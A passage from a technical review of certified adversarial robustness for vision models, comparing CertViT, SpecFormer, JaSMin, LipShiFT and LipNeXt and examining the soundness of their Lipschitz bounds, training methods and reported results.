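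After processing all layers, Gupta and Verma briefly train the whole network again to recover lost accuracy. They do not constrain the weights during this stage, so they cannot choose the bound in advance and must compute it from the final weights.

### Is the certificate sound?

L2 attention has a global Lipschitz bound, so a sound certificate is possible, but the published description of CertViT is not enough to establish that its certificates are sound.

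Gupta and Verma give no formula for the attention bound they use. This matters because the Euclidean bound printed by Kim and colleagues is too small when the norm of the query matrix exceeds 1. They also do not mention normalisation, although standard vision transformers apply LayerNorm, whose slope can be in the hundreds, before every attention and feed-forward step. For GELU they read a maximum slope of 1.12 off a graph, but the true value is 1.129. Over twelve layers, this error alone can make the bound about 10% too small.

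The reported bounds are also surprisingly low. ViT-T/16, the smallest ImageNet model, ends with a bound of 10.9. It has 24 residual connections, so if the first and last layers have norm 1, the branches need bounds of about 0.1 on average. With 197 tokens, the Euclidean bound for a 64-dimensional L2 attention head is about 24 times the product of its matrix norms, so that product would have to be about 0.004. CertViT would have had to achieve this within a few epochs while losing less than five points of accuracy. This is possible, especially if the first or last layer shrinks distances, but a calculation that leaves out residual connections or normalisation would also produce small numbers. Gupta and Verma name residual branches as one reason ordinary models have huge bounds, but they do not explain how their own calculation accounts for them.

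### CertViT's results

The certified radius is 1.58 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 36/255 for all other datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. DeiT-T has the same architecture as ViT-T/16 but is trained differently.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary model: clean | CertViT: clean | CertViT: certified | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers | 98.6% | 97.8% | 54.5% | 1.2 |
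| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 81.4% | 75.1% | 33.1% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 layers | 55.3% | 46.2% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 12 layers | 42.4% | 36.3% | 2.3% | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-T/16 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-T | 72.6% | 67.2% | 17.3% | 13.6 |

The other twelve ImageNet models kept between 63% and 78% clean accuracy, but CertViT certified no images for any of them. ViT-S/16 had the lowest bound of the twelve, 72.9, so certifying an image at radius 36/255 would have required the correct class to lead by 14.6. The largest Swin model had a bound of about 4 × 10¹⁰. Gupta and Verma explain that their upper bound is very loose and grows with depth and size.

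Much of the difficulty seems to come from the transformer design. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure certified 69.1% of images for a seven-layer convolutional network, about twice as many as for the transformer. Gupta and Verma also tried three earlier training methods on the transformers, and none certified any image.

Gupta and Verma published CertViT at an ICML 2023 workshop, and there seems to be no independent reproduction. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists the same accuracies for CertViT but gives parameter counts ten times too high. Menon, Franco and Günnemann criticise CertViT for needing many iterations and scaling poorly to harder datasets. Their own model, which replaces attention with shifts, certifies nearly twice as many CIFAR-10 images as CertViT.

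The CertViT paper is inconsistent about details needed to repeat its experiments. The main text gives β = 0.01 and η = 0.1, while the appendix gives β = 0.1 and η = 0.01 for most models. The CIFAR-100 transformer has 10 layers in the main text and 12 in the appendix. The ordinary ImageNet models are also less accurate than usual. For example, the tiny Swin model scores 72.6%, while Qi and colleagues list it at 81.3%. The released code may resolve some of this, but the certified accuracies are best treated as unconfirmed until someone reruns it.

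### SpecFormer

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, leave the attention rule unchanged and add a term to the training loss:

λ · Σ ( σ(W_Q)² + σ(W_K)² + σ(W_V)² ).

The sum runs over all heads and layers, and σ is the spectral norm of the query, key or value matrix. One round of power iteration per training step estimates each norm. This gives an underestimate, which does little harm in a penalty but would invalidate a certificate.

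They justify the penalty with a local bound for inputs within distance δ of an input X:

N(N + 1) · (‖X‖ + δ)² · ( ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖ ),

where N is the number of tokens and ‖X‖ is the Euclidean length of the whole input. With 196 tokens of length 1 and all matrix norms equal to 1, the formula gives about 15 million for a single head. For inputs close to zero, it is too small. Two one-dimensional tokens at zero, with all weights equal to 1, have a slope of 1, but the formula gives 0.12 for δ = 0.1. The formula explains why smaller matrices should help, but it cannot certify anything in practice.

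The researchers fine-tuned models already trained on ImageNet for 40 more epochs, then attacked them with methods that search for small image changes that cause misclassification. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, and here it could change each colour value by up to 2/255. AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ViT-B, then that of the same model with the penalty. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

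| Dataset | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 31.9% → 52.9% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% → 85.7% | 14.1% → 27.5% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Imagenette | 98.4% → 99.8% | 52.6% → 58.4% | 11.6% → 20.0% |

The gains under PGD are large, but AutoAttack still breaks most predictions. On full ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose only from 10.8% to 11.6%. When the penalty was combined with adversarial training, ViT-B improved slightly on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 fell from 26.1% to 22.8%.

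Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. For the tiny Swin model on CIFAR-10, PGD breaks fewer predictions than a one-step attack, although more steps should make an attack stronger. The PGD scores of all four comparison models on the two CIFAR datasets are exact multiples of 1/128, as if they came from a single batch of 128 images. SpecFormer's scores do not fit this pattern.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues also tested L2 attention and LipsFormer. Under ordinary training, the ViT-B versions of both did worse than dot-product attention against every attack on all three datasets in the table. A finite Lipschitz constant alone therefore did not make a model harder to attack. The constant's size relative to the margins also matters, and ordinary training controls neither the size nor the margins.

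### JaSMin

Yudin and colleagues penalise the attention weights instead of the weight matrices. Their method, JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), adds

λ · Σ max log g₁

to the loss. Here g₁ = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂) is the limit on the softmax slope from their local bound, with p₁ and p₂ a token's two largest attention weights. The maximum is over the tokens in a head, and the sum is over all heads and layers. The penalty favours weights that are either nearly equal or concentrated on one token. For example, if training brings g₁ below 0.09, the largest weight must be below 0.1 or above 0.9.

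An alternative version penalises the ratio of two such numbers:

λ · Σ max log (g₁ / g_k), with g_k = p_k · (1 − p_k + p_{k+1}),

where p_k is the k-th largest weight. The ratio is 1 when the k largest weights are equal, so this version pushes each token to spread its attention over at least k others. A token that puts 0.99 of its weight on one of 196 tokens and divides the rest equally has a small softmax slope, but for k = 10 its ratio is about 194. The alternative version does not suit models that generate text, because the first tokens of a text have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

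Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-100 and reran SpecFormer in the same set-up. The numbers are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| SpecFormer, all three matrices | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, g₁ | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, ratio with k = 10 | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

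SpecFormer's large gains did not reappear in this rerun. The rerun's ordinary model was more accurate on clean images than SpecFormer was in its own paper, so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline. JaSMin does better against PGD, but its advantage under AutoAttack is small. On CIFAR-10, both methods reach 4.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at their best settings, compared with 2.1% for ordinary training. JaSMin's largest improvement under AutoAttack was on Imagenette, from 6.9% to 12.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

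### Penalties, limits and proofs

A penalty discourages large spectral norms but still allows them. With SpecFormer's penalty and λ = 0.01, raising a spectral norm from 5 to 6 adds 0.11 to the loss. If the larger matrix lowers the classification error term by more than 0.11, training will enlarge it. With an enforced limit of 5, if an update raises the norm to 6, the training procedure multiplies the matrix by 5/6 before continuing, regardless of the effect on classification error.

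A certificate requires a proven bound for the whole network, with its final weights, that holds everywhere within the certified radius, and neither approach provides one on its own. CertViT does not enforce a limit, but its attention rule has a global bound, so a bound for the whole network can be computed after training. Enforcing a limit on the matrices of a dot-product model would not be enough unless something also limited the size of the tokens.

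Yudin and colleagues measured the model's sensitivity at every CIFAR-100 test image by computing the spectral norm of its Jacobian, leaving out the layer that cuts the image into patches. JaSMin lowered this norm considerably, while SpecFormer hardly changed its average. These norms are slopes at individual points, and the slope may be much larger a short distance away, as in the earlier example with the tokens 1, 10 and −10. JaSMin also does not stop the weight matrices from growing, which can cancel the effect of a smaller softmax slope. It does not guarantee any particular value of the local Lipschitz constant, although Luo and colleagues describe it as constraining that constant.

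Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may break more predictions, while a sound certificate gives a lower limit. For CertViT on CIFAR-10, 42.7% of images withstood PGD and 33.1% were certified, so the true figure lies between the two if the certificates are sound. SpecFormer and JaSMin have only the upper limit, which can be far too high. For example, one JaSMin model's accuracy was 32.6% under PGD but 3.6% under AutoAttack with the same permitted change to the input.

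## LipShiFT and LipNeXt, which replace attention with shifts

CertViT, SpecFormer and JaSMin all keep some form of attention. Two other image models, LipShiFT and LipNeXt, replace it with shifts, which pass information between tokens by moving some of each token's numbers to a neighbouring token. The LipShiFT paper still calls its model a vision transformer because it keeps much of the layout of one. Since neither model contains attention, their results are evidence about certified image models but not about Lipschitz-bounded attention.

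### The shift operation

The entries of a token's vector are its channels. A shift moves some channels one token position to the right, moves others one to the left, and leaves the rest in place. The table shows four tokens with three channels each.

| Channel | Tokens 1 to 4 before | Tokens 1 to 4 after |
|---|---|---|
| First, moves right | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second, moves left | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 5 |
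| Third, stays | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

Token 2 starts as (2, 6, 10) and becomes (1, 7, 10), so it now holds one number from each neighbour and one of its own. Numbers shifted past one end re-enter at the other (circular padding). The patches of an image form a grid, so an image model shifts one group of channels up, one down, one left and one right.

A shift puts the numbers in its input in a different order, and it reorders the difference between two inputs in the same way. For example, if the first channel of token 1 rises by 0.3 and the third channel of token 3 rises by 0.4, the input moves by 0.5. After the shift, the 0.3 is in token 2 and the 0.4 is still in token 3, so the output also moves by 0.5. Because a shift never changes a distance, its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 for any token size and sequence length. Brau and colleagues note that a shift is a permutation and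 therefore orthogonal.

Shifts are less flexible than attention because they ignore content. An attention head can find the token that matches a query anywhere in the sequence, whereas a shift always fetches numbers from the next position. Information travels one position per layer, so a model with 32 layers can connect tokens at most 32 steps apart before its final pooling step. This covers a good part of a grid of image patches but would severely limit the model on long texts.

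### How LipShiFT changes ShiftViT

LipShiFT starts from ShiftViT, a 2022 image model that replaced attention with shifts and achieved ImageNet accuracy similar to that of attention-based models. ShiftViT has no useful Lipschitz bound because its other parts can greatly amplify small changes in their input. Menon and colleagues replaced these parts in LipShiFT, which they presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

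| Part of ShiftViT | Replacement in LipShiFT | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GroupNorm | CenterNorm | No division by a standard deviation that may be close to zero |
| GELU | MinMax | The constant falls from 1.129 to 1 |
| Feed-forward network | Linear residual convolution | One spectral norm covers the residual connection too |
| Adaptive average pooling | Ordinary average pooling | Simpler to bound at a fixed image size |
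| Ordinary output layer | Normalised output layer | Helps certification when there are many classes |

MinMax takes channels in pairs and outputs the larger number in each pair first. It only reorders the numbers, so it keeps them all, while ReLU replaces negative ones with zero.

The linear residual convolution computes x + Wx with no nonlinear function inside the branch, so the whole step is a single matrix, I + W. One can compute its spectral norm directly instead of using the usual bound for residual connections, 1 + ‖W‖. For example, if W multiplies every vector by −0.5, the step halves all distances and its spectral norm is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

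Menon and colleagues take the largest absolute scaling factor in CenterNorm as its Lipschitz constant. This is correct for the formula they print, which only subtracts the mean and rescales. Qi and colleagues' original version also multiplies by a factor slightly above 1. If the LipShiFT code kept that factor, each CenterNorm step would make the bound slightly too small.

### Training with the EMMA loss

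The training loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), uses the network's current Lipschitz bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues added the same amount to the score of every wrong class, which demands the full target radius against all classes at once. EMMA adjusts the amount for each class according to how close the network currently is to predicting it. The wrong class closest to being predicted often changes during training, and Menon and colleagues argue that EMMA handles this better because it works on all the wrong classes together.

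The target radius starts at 0 and rises linearly to 36/255, so the network first learns to classify and then to classify with a margin. Unlike LipNeXt, LipShiFT does not force its layers to be 1-Lipschitz. The loss favours a bound that is small relative to the margins, but the bound can take any value.

### LipShiFT's results

The table gives LipShiFT's accuracy on its three datasets, all at radius 36/255. The models have 49 million parameters, and some were also trained on 5 million images generated by a diffusion model.

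| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% | 192.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 73.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 427.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 43.3% | 34.1% | 37.0% | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 44.5% | 35.8% | 37.8% | 68.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | No | 36.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% | 26.7 |

A network with a Lipschitz bound of 427.2 can certify an image at radius 36/255 only if the correct class's score is at least about 85 higher than any other. The network with the largest bound still certifies the most images because its scores are also large.

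LipShiFT improves greatly on CertViT, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where CertViT certified 2.3% of images. But LipShiFT is well behind convolutional networks. LiResNet, a 1-Lipschitz-style convolutional design from some of the researchers who later built LipNeXt, certifies 78.1% on CIFAR-10, 13 points more than LipShiFT with the same number of parameters and generated images. An older convolutional network with only 2 million parameters certifies 60.7% and has higher clean accuracy than LipShiFT.

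Menon and colleagues write that LipShiFT certifies more images than five earlier convolutional methods, including skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC). On CIFAR-10, it leads SOC by 0.2 points without generated images. But on CIFAR-100, SOC certifies 34.8% of images and LipShiFT 34.1%.

Larger versions, with up to 195 million parameters, had higher certified accuracy. The two largest had not converged after 800 epochs, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

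### LipShiFT's dropout factor

The certified figures for LipShiFT depend on a questionable adjustment to its Lipschitz bound. LipShiFT uses dropout during training, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero with probability p. To compensate, Menon and colleagues multiply the trained model's bound by 1 − p when they certify it, but they do not prove that the smaller number is still a bound.

Dropout is off when a trained model makes predictions. In PyTorch, which they used, it then passes its input on unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying by 1 − p would be valid only if the bound already contained a factor of 1/(1 − p), and they do not mention one. Without that factor, a model trained with p = 0.2 and certified at 36/255 would have a proven radius of only about 29/255.

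Menon and colleagues tested dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6, and the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy. They attribute this essentially to the factor in the Lipschitz calculation, which makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large at p = 0.6.

AutoAttack never pushed accuracy below the certified figure. This is only weak evidence that the certificates are valid, because the result would often be the same if the certified radius were somewhat too large. LipShiFT's certified accuracies are best treated as provisional until someone recomputes the bounds without the factor.

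### The LipNeXt block

Hu and colleagues presented LipNeXt at ICLR 2026. Every part of it is 1-Lipschitz, so the bound for the whole network is 1 at any depth. A block processes its input X as follows:

1. Add a learned number p to each position, the same for all channels.
2. Multiply each token by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels.
4. Multiply each token by Rᵀ, which undoes R, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant vector b.
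5. Apply a nonlinear function called β-Abs.

As a formula, the block computes

β-Abs( M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b ),

where S is the shift. Adding p or b moves all inputs equally, so it does not change the distance between them. The matrices preserve distances because they are orthogonal, and the shift does so because it only reorders numbers.

Without R, every block would shift the same channels. Training R determines which combinations of channels move. Rᵀ undoes R on the channels that S leaves in place, and by default S moves only a quarter of them. Most of the signal therefore passes through this part of the block unchanged, somewhat as it would through a residual connection, but without doubling the bound.

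β-Abs replaces the numbers in a share β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others alone. Taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. It also keeps distances between numbers of the same sign: −3 and −5 become 3 and 5, still 2 apart, while ReLU would turn both into 0. With β = 0.5, β-Abs between two fixed orthogonal matrices is identical to MinMax. Hu and colleagues use β = 0.75.

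At the end, the network combines all positions into one vector. L2 pooling squares a channel's values at all positions, adds them up and takes the square root. By the triangle inequality, this is 1-Lipschitz. A plain average is also 1-Lipschitz, but it lets opposite values cancel. A channel with the values 3, −3, 3 and −3 has an average of 0 and an L2 pool of 6.

### Updates that keep the matrices orthogonal

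An ordinary training step changes each entry of a matrix separately, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. Suppose a step changes the off-diagonal entries of the 2 × 2 identity matrix to 0.03 and −0.03. The new matrix multiplies the length of every vector by 1.00045. After 1,000 such steps, lengths would grow by 57%.

Most earlier 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this by training an unconstrained matrix and converting it to an orthogonal one, for example with the Cayley transform. They must do this conversion and compute gradients through it at every training step. Hu and colleagues instead train the orthogonal matrix itself, using an update rule that moves along the curved surface, or manifold, of orthogonal matrices.

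First, it removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors. If G is the gradient for the matrix X, what remains is

G − X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX).

Multiplying this by Xᵀ gives a matrix that changes sign when flipped across its diagonal. The rule scales this matrix by the learning rate to get a small update A, and replaces X with X · exp(A). The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal. In two dimensions, if A has −0.03 and 0.03 off the diagonal, exp(A) is a rotation by 0.03 radians, which preserves lengths.

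The printed algorithm, which adapts the Adam optimizer, omits the multiplication by Xᵀ that appears in the paper's earlier formula. Without it, the update would not preserve lengths. If X were a quarter turn, for example, exp(A) would enlarge or shrink every vector instead of rotating it. The omission is presumably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method needs to restore the factor.

### The truncated exponential and its two stabilisers

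An exact matrix exponential is expensive for matrices thousands of channels wide. Large models train with small learning rates, however, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + ½A² + …

Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They stop at A² if the norm is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ if it is below 1. Otherwise they compute the full exponential. Each update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications.

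The truncated series is only nearly orthogonal. In the example with 0.03, stopping at A² multiplies lengths by about 1.0000001. Lengths grow whichever way the rotation goes, so the errors do not cancel, and over 100,000 steps the matrix would stretch vectors by about 1%. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 such matrices, R, Rᵀ and M in each block. If each stretched vectors by 1% in the same direction, the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 2.6 instead of 1, and its certified radii would be 2.6 times too large.

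Two additions counter this drift and stabilise training. The first replaces X with the closest orthogonal matrix by computing the singular value decomposition of X and setting all singular values to 1. This is slow, but it happens only at the end of each epoch.

The second adapts Lookahead, a technique that every few steps moves the weights back to halfway between their current and earlier values. For orthogonal matrices, LipNeXt adds up the updates A since the last such step, halves the total and multiplies the earlier matrix by the exponential of the result. If the earlier matrix is the identity and the current one is a quarter turn, this gives an eighth of a turn, which preserves lengths. Averaging the two matrices directly would shrink every vector to 71% of its length.

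### Length-preserving depthwise convolutions

Image models commonly mix neighbouring positions with depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately and replace every value with a weighted sum of the values around it. The weights form a small grid, called the kernel, which is the same at all positions.

Hu and colleagues justify the use of shifts by proving that a depthwise convolution with circular padding preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry and that entry is 1 or −1. When the entry is 1, the convolution is a shift, so LipNeXt uses the simplest possible convolution, although they call it convolution-free.

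One half of the theorem is immediate, since a kernel with a single 1 only moves values. The proof of the other half has a gap. It shows that the entries add up to 1 or −1 and that their squares add up to 1, but these conditions do not imply its conclusion that only one entry can be non-zero. On a ring of four tokens, the kernel (½, −½, −½, −½) meets both conditions and preserves all lengths, although none of its entries is zero.

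The theorem does hold when the kernel is small compared with the image. A kernel that preserves lengths must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel has two or more non-zero entries, some shift leaves only its first non-zero entry overlapping with the copy's last one. The dot product is then the product of these two numbers, which is not zero, so the kernel cannot preserve lengths. For kernels three positions wide, a row of five tokens is long enough for this argument.

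The theorem does not show that shifts are the best 1-Lipschitz way to mix positions. Convolutions that also mix channels can preserve lengths with learned weights, as in BRONet. A depthwise kernel can also be 1-Lipschitz without preserving lengths. For example, averaging neighbouring values never enlarges a distance, but it turns the row 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros, and later layers cannot recover the original values.

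### Which parts of LipNeXt matter

The theorem requires circular padding, which makes the left edge of an image the neighbour of its right edge. Padding with zeros instead avoids this but discards the values shifted past the edges. Hu and colleagues suspected that zeros help mainly by marking where the edges are, and that the learned number p at each position can give the network the same information.

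They tested this and other choices on a model with 256 million parameters. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No shift | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| Shift of all channels | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No position numbers | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zero padding, no position numbers | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| Zero padding | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| MinMax instead of β-Abs | 84.4% | 72.7% |
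| β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |
| No reset at the end of each epoch | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% |

Zero padding is slightly better than circular padding without position numbers and slightly worse with them. This fits the explanation, but the differences are 0.2 to 0.6 points, and the table has only one result for each variant. Removing the shift clearly hurts, since without it no information passes between positions until the final pooling. Moving all channels also hurts, perhaps because no channel then preserves the original positions.

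### Results on small images

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, all trained without generated images. AOL and SLL rescale matrices to keep their spectral norms at or below 1.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
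| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
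| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt is the best model at the smaller radii on all three datasets. Hu and colleagues name one exception to its lead, AOL on CIFAR-10 at 108/255. In their table, SLL also beats both LipNeXt models there, and it ties with the larger LipNeXt on CIFAR-100 at the same radius. Part of AOL's advantage probably comes from its training loss. According to Brau and colleagues, AOL's developers added a temperature setting that raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

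Hu and colleagues also write that the 64-million-parameter model beats earlier networks of similar size by clear margins. The margins are clear on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the model leads BRONet by only 0.6 points at 36/255, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower on both CIFAR datasets.

The larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one on CIFAR-10 at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on new ones. Adding generated images to the training data helps. The 256-million-parameter model then certifies 79.2% at 36/255, and a 512-million-parameter model reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. BRONet's orthogonal layers, with 68 million parameters and generated images, certify 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the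 same radii. Much of the 512-million-parameter model's lead over BRONet is in clean accuracy and at the smallest radius.

### Results on ImageNet

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks did poorly on the full ImageNet data, and LipNeXt's size matters most there. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the two radii, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. Each clean accuracy in the table is from the model trained for that radius.

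| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, model for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83M | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
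| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points in certified accuracy over earlier work at 36/255. This holds against models trained without generated images, the best of which is BRONet at 37.6%. BRONet trained with generated images reaches 40.7%. The larger LipNeXt beats that by 0.5 points, or about 250 of the 50,000 test images, with 23 times as many parameters. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies slightly fewer images than this BRONet. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still clearly higher, by 4.7 points for the larger model.

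The comparison also puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage in one respect, because it was trained on ImageNet without generated images. Such images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points and might help LipNeXt, but Hu and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet.

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is larger, but the comparison includes only one earlier model, a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. Nobody seems to have trained BRONet for that radius, so the gain reflects both a much larger model and a different design. Randomized smoothing certifies considerably more images at this radius.

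LipNeXt's efficiency is a clearer advantage. On eight H100 processors, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is about a twelfth of its size. BRONet computes its convolutions with Fourier transforms, which require complex numbers and more precise arithmetic. LipNeXt uses only ordinary matrix multiplications and shifts, so it can train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which LiResNet sometimes overflowed.

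### Scaling width and depth

Hu and colleagues tested how accuracy grows with model size on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1. The first two result columns are for models with 32 blocks and increasing width (the number of channels), and the last two are for models with 2,048 channels and increasing depth. Each row compares models of about equal size.

| Parameters | Wider: clean | Wider: certified | Deeper: clean | Deeper: certified |
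|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128M | 43.5% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Widening the model raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points for each doubling of the parameters, up to the largest model, but adding depth stops helping at 64 blocks. *LiST* (2026) notes that forcing every layer to be 1-Lipschitz often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certificates need. Wider layers may partly make up for this. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

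In another test, Hu and colleagues fixed the size at one billion parameters and varied the depth. The model with 32 blocks did best, with 30.0% certified accuracy, compared with 28.6% to 29.6% at the other depths. However, the model with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels has different results in the two tests. Its certified accuracy is 26.8% in the earlier depth test and 28.9% in the fixed-size test, and its clean accuracy differs by 2.6 points. The training settings may have differed, or one entry may be wrong. The 2.1-point gap in certified accuracy is larger than the 32-block model's lead over any other depth, which is at most 1.4 points.

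### Rounding errors and attacks

LipNeXt's certificates assume that R and M are exactly orthogonal and that arithmetic is exact. Brau and colleagues point out that training in reduced precision makes the Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. It is safer to compute an upper bound on the spectral norm of each final matrix and include these bounds in the certificate. Gram iteration, unlike power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping it early does not produce false certificates.

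Rounding in the network's own calculations is a separate problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three small fully connected networks with a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. In float16, they occurred at radii up to 0.009, about 2/255. He also searched certified test images at the usual radii in 32-bit arithmetic and found no false certificates.

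The result changes when an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a very large constant to the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors become about a million times larger. On the CIFAR-10 network, 370 of the certified test images (7.9%) then had an altered version within the certified radius that the network classified differently.

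Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate many of LipNeXt's certificates at 36/255, but nobody seems to have checked. Bfloat16 is about eight times coarser than float16, and errors have more opportunity to build up in a network with 32 wide blocks. Hu and colleagues report training in bfloat16 but do not say which precision they used for certification. Murray's method covers fully connected networks and would have to be extended to L2 pooling.

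Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt, and no independent attack on it seems to have appeared by October 2026. An attack would help find mistakes in the code and show how many of the uncertified images are robust. For LiResNet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 78.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 82.3%, so only about 4 points remain uncertain.

LipNeXt's Euclidean certificates, like BRONet's, do not cover attacks that can change every colour value by up to a fixed amount, which would probably succeed more often. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, reports that the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 81.6% to 68.8% when each value can change by up to 2/255, and to 21.0% at 8/255.

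No later 1-Lipschitz model seems to have exceeded LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that they still know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

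## Keeping weight matrices bounded during training

A transformer's Lipschitz bound depends on the spectral norms of its weight matrices, and training changes these matrices thousands of times. Many matrices in LipsFormer, by Qi and colleagues, start with a norm of 1. A training step that adds a matrix of norm 0.01 can raise this to 1.01, and a thousand such steps can raise it to 11. Smaller growth also matters in a deep network. If 24 matrices in sequence each grow from norm 1 to 1.5, the bound for the sequence rises from 1 to about 16,800.

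A rule that limits the size of a weight matrix at every training step has to undo any growth the update caused, so it is easier to design if the size of the update is known.

### The size of a training step

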